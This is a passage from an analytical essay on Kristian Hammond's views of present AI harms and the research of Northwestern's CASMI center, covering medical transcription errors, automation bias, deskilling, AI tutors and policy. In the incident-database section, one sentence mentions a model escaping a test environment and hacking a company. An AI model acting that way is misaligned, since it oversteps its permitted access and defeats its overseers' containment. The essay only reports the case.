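Hammond found the same weak check in hospitals, many of which record consultations with speech-to-text software such as OpenAI's Whisper. In a commentary from December 2024, *Recognizing the Risks of Speech-to-Text in Medicine and Acting on Them*, he wrote that the software can mishear a word or fill a silence with a guess at what might come next. Hospitals count on doctors to correct the transcript, but Hammond noted that as people get used to these systems, "our checks on them fade over time."

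*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured these inventions by running Whisper on recorded interviews with people with and without aphasia, a disorder that makes speech difficult. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in themselves, for example because they added violence or a false diagnosis. Inventions were more common in recordings with longer silences, as one would expect from Hammond's explanation.

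Each of these recordings was a short segment of an interview, so the rate for a whole consultation would be higher than 1%. If every consultation had fifty such segments, each with an independent 1% chance of an invention, about 40% of consultations would contain at least one. Real errors probably cluster in difficult recordings, which would make the share lower.

The measurements date from 2023, and Whisper improved even while the researchers were studying it. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, studied the next step, in which a language model turns a transcript into a clinical note. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in such notes and found that 1.47% were hallucinations, 44% of which they judged serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45%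 of the sentences in the transcripts, and a doctor may find an omission harder to notice than an invention. OpenAI warns against using Whisper in "high-risk domains," according to Mind Matters' *Despite OpenAI's warnings, AI transcription use grows in medicine*. Elsayed (2026), in the review *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, concludes that hospitals have adopted the software faster than anyone has understood its risks.

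These error rates don't show whether doctors catch the mistakes, and an experiment on mammograms suggests that they often don't. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. This happened before anyone had time to get used to the system, so Hammond may even be too optimistic in supposing that people check an AI's output well at first.

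An AI search engine nearly misled Hammond himself. Before a trip to New Orleans in 2025, he had heard that a partial solar eclipse might be visible there early in the morning, so he looked it up. The search engine's answer was that the moon would cover 82% of the sun, in the afternoon. "I got so excited," he told Morris. Then he realized that an eclipse that big would have been on the news. The search engine had described the previous year's eclipse, which people had written much more about.

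He caught the error because the answer conflicted with something he already knew. In May 2024 he had already complained that Google's AI summaries gave users content without letting them decide which source was more authoritative, according to Northwestern Now's *What Google AI means for you* (2024). People who never make such decisions may get worse at them.

### Skill loss

Hammond now fears most that people will lose the ability to deal with ambiguity because AI search gives them answers so easily that they no longer have to. "For me, that's the worst thing imaginable," he told Morris. He surely didn't mean that losing this kind of reasoning would be worse than human extinction, but he also called it "horrible for humanity," so he considers it a serious harm.

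Losing reasoning skills to machines would be more serious than losing many other skills. Few people suffer from being slow at long division, since calculators are nearly always right and nearly always at hand. But people need reasoning to check the machines, for example to notice that a medical note makes no sense or that a video is too convenient to be true. If they lost it, most of the other harms on Hammond's list would get worse. Hammond doesn't make this argument explicitly, but it is a good reason for putting skill loss first.

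The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without the AI once they were used to it.

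Four Polish centers introduced the AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

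A one-fifth drop in the share of patients with a detected adenoma is large for three months, but lost skill may not explain all of it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centers also did 734 examinations with AI in the second period, which brought the total to 1,382, up from 795, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it arrived. If the AI helps at all, that suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were more tired. The result is a serious warning, but it needs to be repeated in a study that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without AI for a long period.

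Spotting a growth on a screen is also different from critical reasoning. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied critical reasoning more directly in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about the task, while those who trusted their own ability more reported thinking more critically. But people are poor judges of how hard they think, and a survey can't establish whether they were losing the ability or just saving effort on easy tasks.

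Shen and Tamkin (2026) later tested learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a software library that was new to them. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, although the AI group had not finished significantly faster. Those who used the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who let it write everything. Failing to gain a skill in this way may be a bigger danger for students than losing one, because they have fewer skills to lose and more to learn.

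### AI as a thinking partner

Hammond would remedy these harms by changing what AI systems do. AI should "amplify rather than replace thought," he said in Northwestern Engineering's *The Future of AI-Enhanced Education*, another interview that appears to be from 2025. He wants it to ask questions instead of answering them, and to comment on a person's work instead of doing it. For complicated issues, he told Morris, it could present several viewpoints and let users reach their own conclusions. The idea goes back at least to April 2024, when, in his article on war, he called for systems that "make it impossible for us to use them without question."

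An experiment in a Turkish high school came close to testing this design. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand students practice mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practiced with only books and notes, while students who had used the hinting version did about as well as that group.

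The design prevented most of the damage, which strongly supports Hammond's diagnosis. But it didn't make the students better at mathematics, as a partner that makes people "smarter" should. The hinting version also had correct solutions and notes on common mistakes, which the ordinary chatbot lacked. Hammond argued in the education interview that accuracy matters less when a system gets people to think. This experiment can't confirm that, because the better tutor was also more accurate.

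Three randomized trials in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching, and their results conflict. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations. This would move an average student to about the 60th percentile and is more than students there typically gain in a year. But the stronger students gained the most, so such a tutor could widen the gap between them and the rest.

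Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those without an AI tutor, which isn't surprising, since students seldom used it. Liu and colleagues (2026) reported the worst result in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, a trial with 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

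Hammond had said that AI teaching would work only if professors were "part of the process," and the success in Sierra Leone, where teachers led the sessions, fits that. The failure at the university fits it less well, because the tutor there was built into the courses. The Tennessee result is a problem for any remedy of this kind, because a system that makes students think is more work for them than one that gives answers, and those who have a choice may well pick the easier one.

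In March 2023, Hammond explained on the radio why schools shouldn't ban ChatGPT. CASMI headed its notice of the interview "ChatGPT Can Help Students Improve Critical Thinking, Research Skills." Two and a half years later, he feared that AI would destroy critical thinking. This doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind, because he had different uses in mind. In *How Educators and Students Should Use Language Models*, from April 2024, he recommended that students check a model's facts and arguments and find out where it works badly. Doing so exercises the critical thinking that students may lose if they just copy the answer.

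The exercise worked well with the ChatGPT of 2023, which made plenty of mistakes for students to find. As chatbots make fewer mistakes, students have less reason to look for them.

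## Hammond's comments on policy and CASMI's research

In June 2023 Hammond wanted rules on biased, addictive and depressing systems "today." Over the next year and a half he commented on many of the laws and proposals that came up. His research center had been studying present harms since before the dispute over extinction, so his opinions may have shaped its work, or the reverse.

### Comments on laws and proposals

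Hammond said on Steve Cochran's radio show that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was partly about making sure federal agencies "take rein over what they see as the problematic areas," according to CASMI. That approach fits his focus on present harms, because a housing or health agency already knows the harms in its own field. But the order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, so people on either side of the extinction dispute could support it.

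The Kids Online Safety Act is much closer to Hammond's 2023 list. Supporters say its restrictions on tech platforms would protect young people from bullying, sexual exploitation and constant scrolling, according to Axios' *Advocates split on how Kids Online Safety Act would protect young people* (2024). Hammond titled his August 2024 commentary "A Step Forward with the Kids Online Safety Act—but with Caution." Some opponents feared the bill would cut young LGBTQ people off from support and company online. Civil liberties groups have long worried about free speech and privacy, especially when a bill pushes websites to check users' ages, Common Dreams reported.

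The bill's history is a good test of why action on present harms is slow. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, after more than a year of public talk about extinction. The House passed a version almost two years later, at the end of June 2026, as part of a larger package called the KIDS Act. Golin, in *Moving Forward with KOSA*, counted four years of effort before that vote. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved several children's bills, with a floor vote to follow, according to CCDH's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* (2026). None of the objections above concerns superintelligence. People who all wanted to protect children disagreed about whether this bill would do it, and judging by the public arguments, that disagreement explains the delay better than distraction by fears of extinction does.

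Hammond was much less pleased with an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. They wanted more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers, because AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In *The Open Letter*, Hammond wrote that he had expected warnings about bias and inequality, misinformation and "the risk of losing control over autonomous systems." He called these "the real dangers," but found a complaint about non-disclosure agreements instead. He wanted the signatories to behave like the soldiers in the film *Spartacus*, who stand up one by one to claim their leader's name, and added that they could write books if OpenAI took all their money.

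Hammond's list of real dangers surprisingly included loss of control alongside bias and misinformation, a year after he had called the idea of extinction a distraction. He may have meant something fairly small, such as a weapon that stops obeying its operator, since he doesn't mention a permanent loss of control over the future. Still, he evidently didn't consider it silly to worry about machines getting out of control.

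His criticism of the letter is weaker. The signatories said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, so saying that they should have spoken up hardly answers them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had already taken the sort of risk Hammond was asking for. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement although it might cost him nearly $2 million in equity, and his public statement about it brought the group together, according to AIWI, which documents whistleblower cases. Hammond had a point about the lack of detail, which Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also noted.

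Putting present harms first is no reason to care less about whistleblowers. Employees are as likely to know that a product is addictive as they are to know that it is hard to control, and outsiders may have no way to find out except from them. In 2017, Hammond opposed a ban on "killer robots" because he thought it would lead to secrecy.

On February 14, 2024, Hammond and Daniel Linna, who teaches engineering and law at Northwestern, briefed members of the Illinois House's cybersecurity and civil judiciary committees. A briefing for the Chicagoland Chamber of Commerce followed in March. Hammond said in Northwestern Engineering's *Engaging with Lawmakers, Business Leaders to Promote AI Safety* (2024) that the people who make regulations needed help to "understand the reality of what they're regulating."

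### How CASMI began

CASMI grew out of the Machine Learning Impact Initiative of 2020 and 2021, a collaboration between Northwestern researchers and Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested products for safety since the 1890s. In *Separating facts and evaluation*, Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues (2022) describe the method that the initiative produced. Evaluators first establish where the data came from, which algorithms the developers used and how the system interacts with its users. They then judge what those facts mean for the goals and values of the field. For instance, a system's rate of false alarms is a fact, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on whether an alarm calls a nurse or sends someone to prison.

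Northwestern launched CASMI in February 2022 with $7 million over three years from Underwriters Laboratories. That August the center published about 200 open questions in its *Roadmap for Research on the Human Impact of Machine Learning Applications* (2022). The roadmap covers immediate harms, such as injury and discrimination, and longer-term ones, such as job loss and the disruption of industries. In February 2023 CASMI announced $2.2 million for eight new projects at seven institutions, or about $275,000 each.

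### Measuring human impact

One project dealt with the choice a hospital might face between two programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in scans of the retina. One program misses more cases and the other raises more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among 10,000 patients program A misses 50 cases and raises 200 false alarms, while program B misses 20 and raises 900. Program A makes far fewer mistakes, 250 against 920. But B catches 30 more patients in time, with 700 more false alarms. To choose between them, the hospital has to know how late treatment and unnecessary appointments affect patients' lives.

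Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, propose a "Human Impact Scorecard" for such choices. They start from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which assesses people's well-being by what they are able to do and be. These capabilities include bodily health and the freedom to associate with others. An evaluator picks the capabilities that matter in the field, chooses a measure for each and compares the products' results. Besides the retina scans, they apply the scorecard to software that predicts whether convicted criminals will reoffend and to face recognition for a secure building.

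The scorecard is a way of measuring harm, but a buyer would still have to collect the measurements, which may be difficult. One expert told Jenkins and Nericcio that nobody could say what damage a particular output was likely to cause, and they accept that most risk assessments still amount to "low, medium, or high." For technical advice on the project, which concerns present harms, they thank Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who is among the most pessimistic people in the field about extinction.

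### Tests for bias

A developer can make a system less fair while trying to make it more accurate. Records often contain blanks and errors, and developers use software to repair them before training a model. Suppose a lender has no income figures for many immigrants, and the software fills each blank with the average income of all applicants. The model then cannot distinguish the well-paid immigrants in that group from the poorly paid ones.

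Shubha Guha and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of repair in a paper included in *Outcomes*, CASMI's list of publications. They examined whether data problems were related to people's sex, race and age, and whether automatic cleaning affected the fairness of the resulting predictions. This is very probably the study that CASMI announced in May 2023, which found that a common technique for improving accuracy was more likely to worsen fairness for historically disadvantaged groups. Some cleaning may do no damage, so the practical lesson is to test a model for fairness before and after cleaning the data.

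Another paper on the list, by Alene Rhea and colleagues (2022), was harsher about two products already on sale, Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict job applicants' personalities. Such predictions are hard to check for accuracy because nobody has an applicant's true personality score, so the researchers tested whether they were stable. A bathroom scale that gives a different weight each time is useless, and you can tell this without knowing your true weight. Both systems were substantially unstable in important respects, and the researchers concluded that neither was a valid test. Hammond most needs this kind of work for his argument, because a regulator or an employer could act on it at once.

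Police software is harder to audit. Some departments use programs that learn from past crime records where to send patrols. Officers record more crime in neighborhoods they patrol heavily, so the program may send them back there. After a CASMI workshop on the subject in 2022, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins (2023) wrote recommendations for developers, police, policymakers and community advocates. Alexander Einarsson and colleagues (2023) removed racially biased features from a patrol model and found that it stayed highly accurate. That is encouraging, but if they judged accuracy against past records, the model may be predicting where police patrol rather than where crime occurs.

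### The AI Incident Database

CASMI also promoted the AI Incident Database, where anyone can report a case in which AI caused harm or nearly did. In March 2023 the database held more than 2,400 reports covering more than 400 incidents. The center supported a conference track on AI incidents and gave its paper award to three Purdue researchers who had built a similar database of political deepfakes.

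Such a collection can't show how common each harm is. Plenty of people will report a fake video of a senator, but someone whose loan application a machine wrongly rejects may never learn that a machine was involved. The collection can also include incidents outside Hammond's list of harms, such as a model escaping from a test environment and hacking a company.

### Sociotechnical evaluation

Sociotechnical evaluation tests a system together with the people and institutions that use it. For example, a transcription program may make few errors in a laboratory and still be dangerous in a hospital where nobody has time to read the transcripts.

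CASMI worked toward this kind of testing at three workshops in 2023. In January, participants discussed how to define safety. Hammond and two colleagues turned the discussion into a white paper with five steps: identify, map, quantify, remedy and prevent harms. They expected the steps to reduce harm from existing systems in the short term and from new ones in the long term. The paper is dated May 2023, the same month Hammond told WTTW that extinction was not a worry for today.

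In July, 32 scholars met to discuss measurement. CASMI's *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence* quotes Hammond as saying "We need to measure harm" and asking how researchers could get "to a real understanding of the impact of these systems." A month earlier he had told Scripps that people understood these harms really well. The two remarks are compatible, since you can know that an app depresses some teenagers without knowing how many or how badly. But regulators need those numbers to write a rule and defend it in court.

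Participants in the October workshop in Washington worked on expanding the voluntary risk guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Seven months later, NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program to study what happens, in NIST's words, "when people interact with AI regularly in realistic settings." Hammond's commentary was titled "The New Dawn of AI Evaluation." In ARIA's pilot, different types of users talked to an application. Reviewers then annotated the conversations and scored whether a risk had materialized and how large the impact was, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence technology.

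ARIA closely resembles CASMI's earlier work, though that doesn't mean the workshop led to it. NIST (2024) connected the program to a task set by Biden's executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that November NIST (2025) still published a report on the pilot that proposed "measurement trees" for combining different kinds of evidence about a system. Of the measures Hammond commented on, ARIA best fits his case for present harms because it needs a product that people can already use.

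In an online experiment on CASMI's list, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues (2023) told participants about relevant information that an AI's prediction had left out. This changed how participants combined the prediction with their own knowledge, but it didn't necessarily improve their decisions. Hammond hopes better design will fix overreliance on AI, but this result suggests that an on-screen reminder of what the AI leaves out won't be enough.

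### Stories about future harms

CASMI also supported research on harms that have not happened yet. Kimon Kieslich and colleagues (2024) asked 106 Americans to write short stories about the good and bad effects personal chatbots might have on people and society, and to explain why those effects mattered. Asking many ordinary people should turn up harms that developers wouldn't think of.

Julia Barnett and colleagues (2024) then tested the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act by having GPT-4 write pairs of scenarios about harm from AI in the media, one without the rules and one with them. A group of 234 people rated the scenarios for severity, plausibility, magnitude and the effect on vulnerable groups. Like much forecasting about superintelligence, these ratings measure what people find believable, which may not be what happens.

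CASMI was willing to study speculative harms, as long as ordinary people could imagine them coming from products they knew. This condition excludes most of what worries Hinton, since a machine that outwits everyone is unlike any product people have used.

### What shaped CASMI's priorities

The 2023 dispute can't have determined CASMI's research direction, because the framework, the launch, the roadmap and the eight new grants all came before the pause letter of March 2023. Hammond's earlier opinions could have, since he helped write the framework and directed the center. But the publications don't match the list he gave in his interviews. Of the 36 on CASMI's page, many deal with fairness or with how people use AI in decisions. None is mainly about addictive design or AI causing depression, though Hammond named both repeatedly in 2023. CASMI invited outside researchers to propose projects,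 which probably explains some of the mismatch.

Influence in the other direction is easier to find. The 2022 roadmap already describes bias as "one of many problems" that come from errors in data, much as Hammond played down bias in his 2025 interview with Morris. It also contrasts a system that recommends solutions with one that criticizes the user's own solutions, and warns that people may "slavishly" trust a system that doesn't explain itself. These ideas underlie Hammond's thinking partner and his fear of overreliance. His priorities may therefore have changed less between 2023 and 2025 than the interviews suggest.

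He may have put those ideas into the roadmap himself. Most likely, his view and the center's program both came out of the work of 2020 and 2021, which suited a sponsor that had spent more than a century asking how products hurt the people who use them. A method built on that question leads almost automatically to present harms, whatever its users think about extinction. Hammond also had a professional interest in present harms, as the head of a center with money to study them. People who suspect AI executives of talking about doom for their own benefit should be equally suspicious of Hammond, though self-interest would not show that either argument is wrong.

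It is unclear how active CASMI still is. In mid-2026 it described itself as funding research and holding workshops twice a year, but the newest item on its news page was from December 2024 and the newest publication on its list was from September 2024. The launch money would have run out in early 2025 unless the sponsor renewed it. A renewal is possible, since UL had expanded its partnership with Northwestern in late 2023. The center may have wound down, or its staff may have stopped updating the website.
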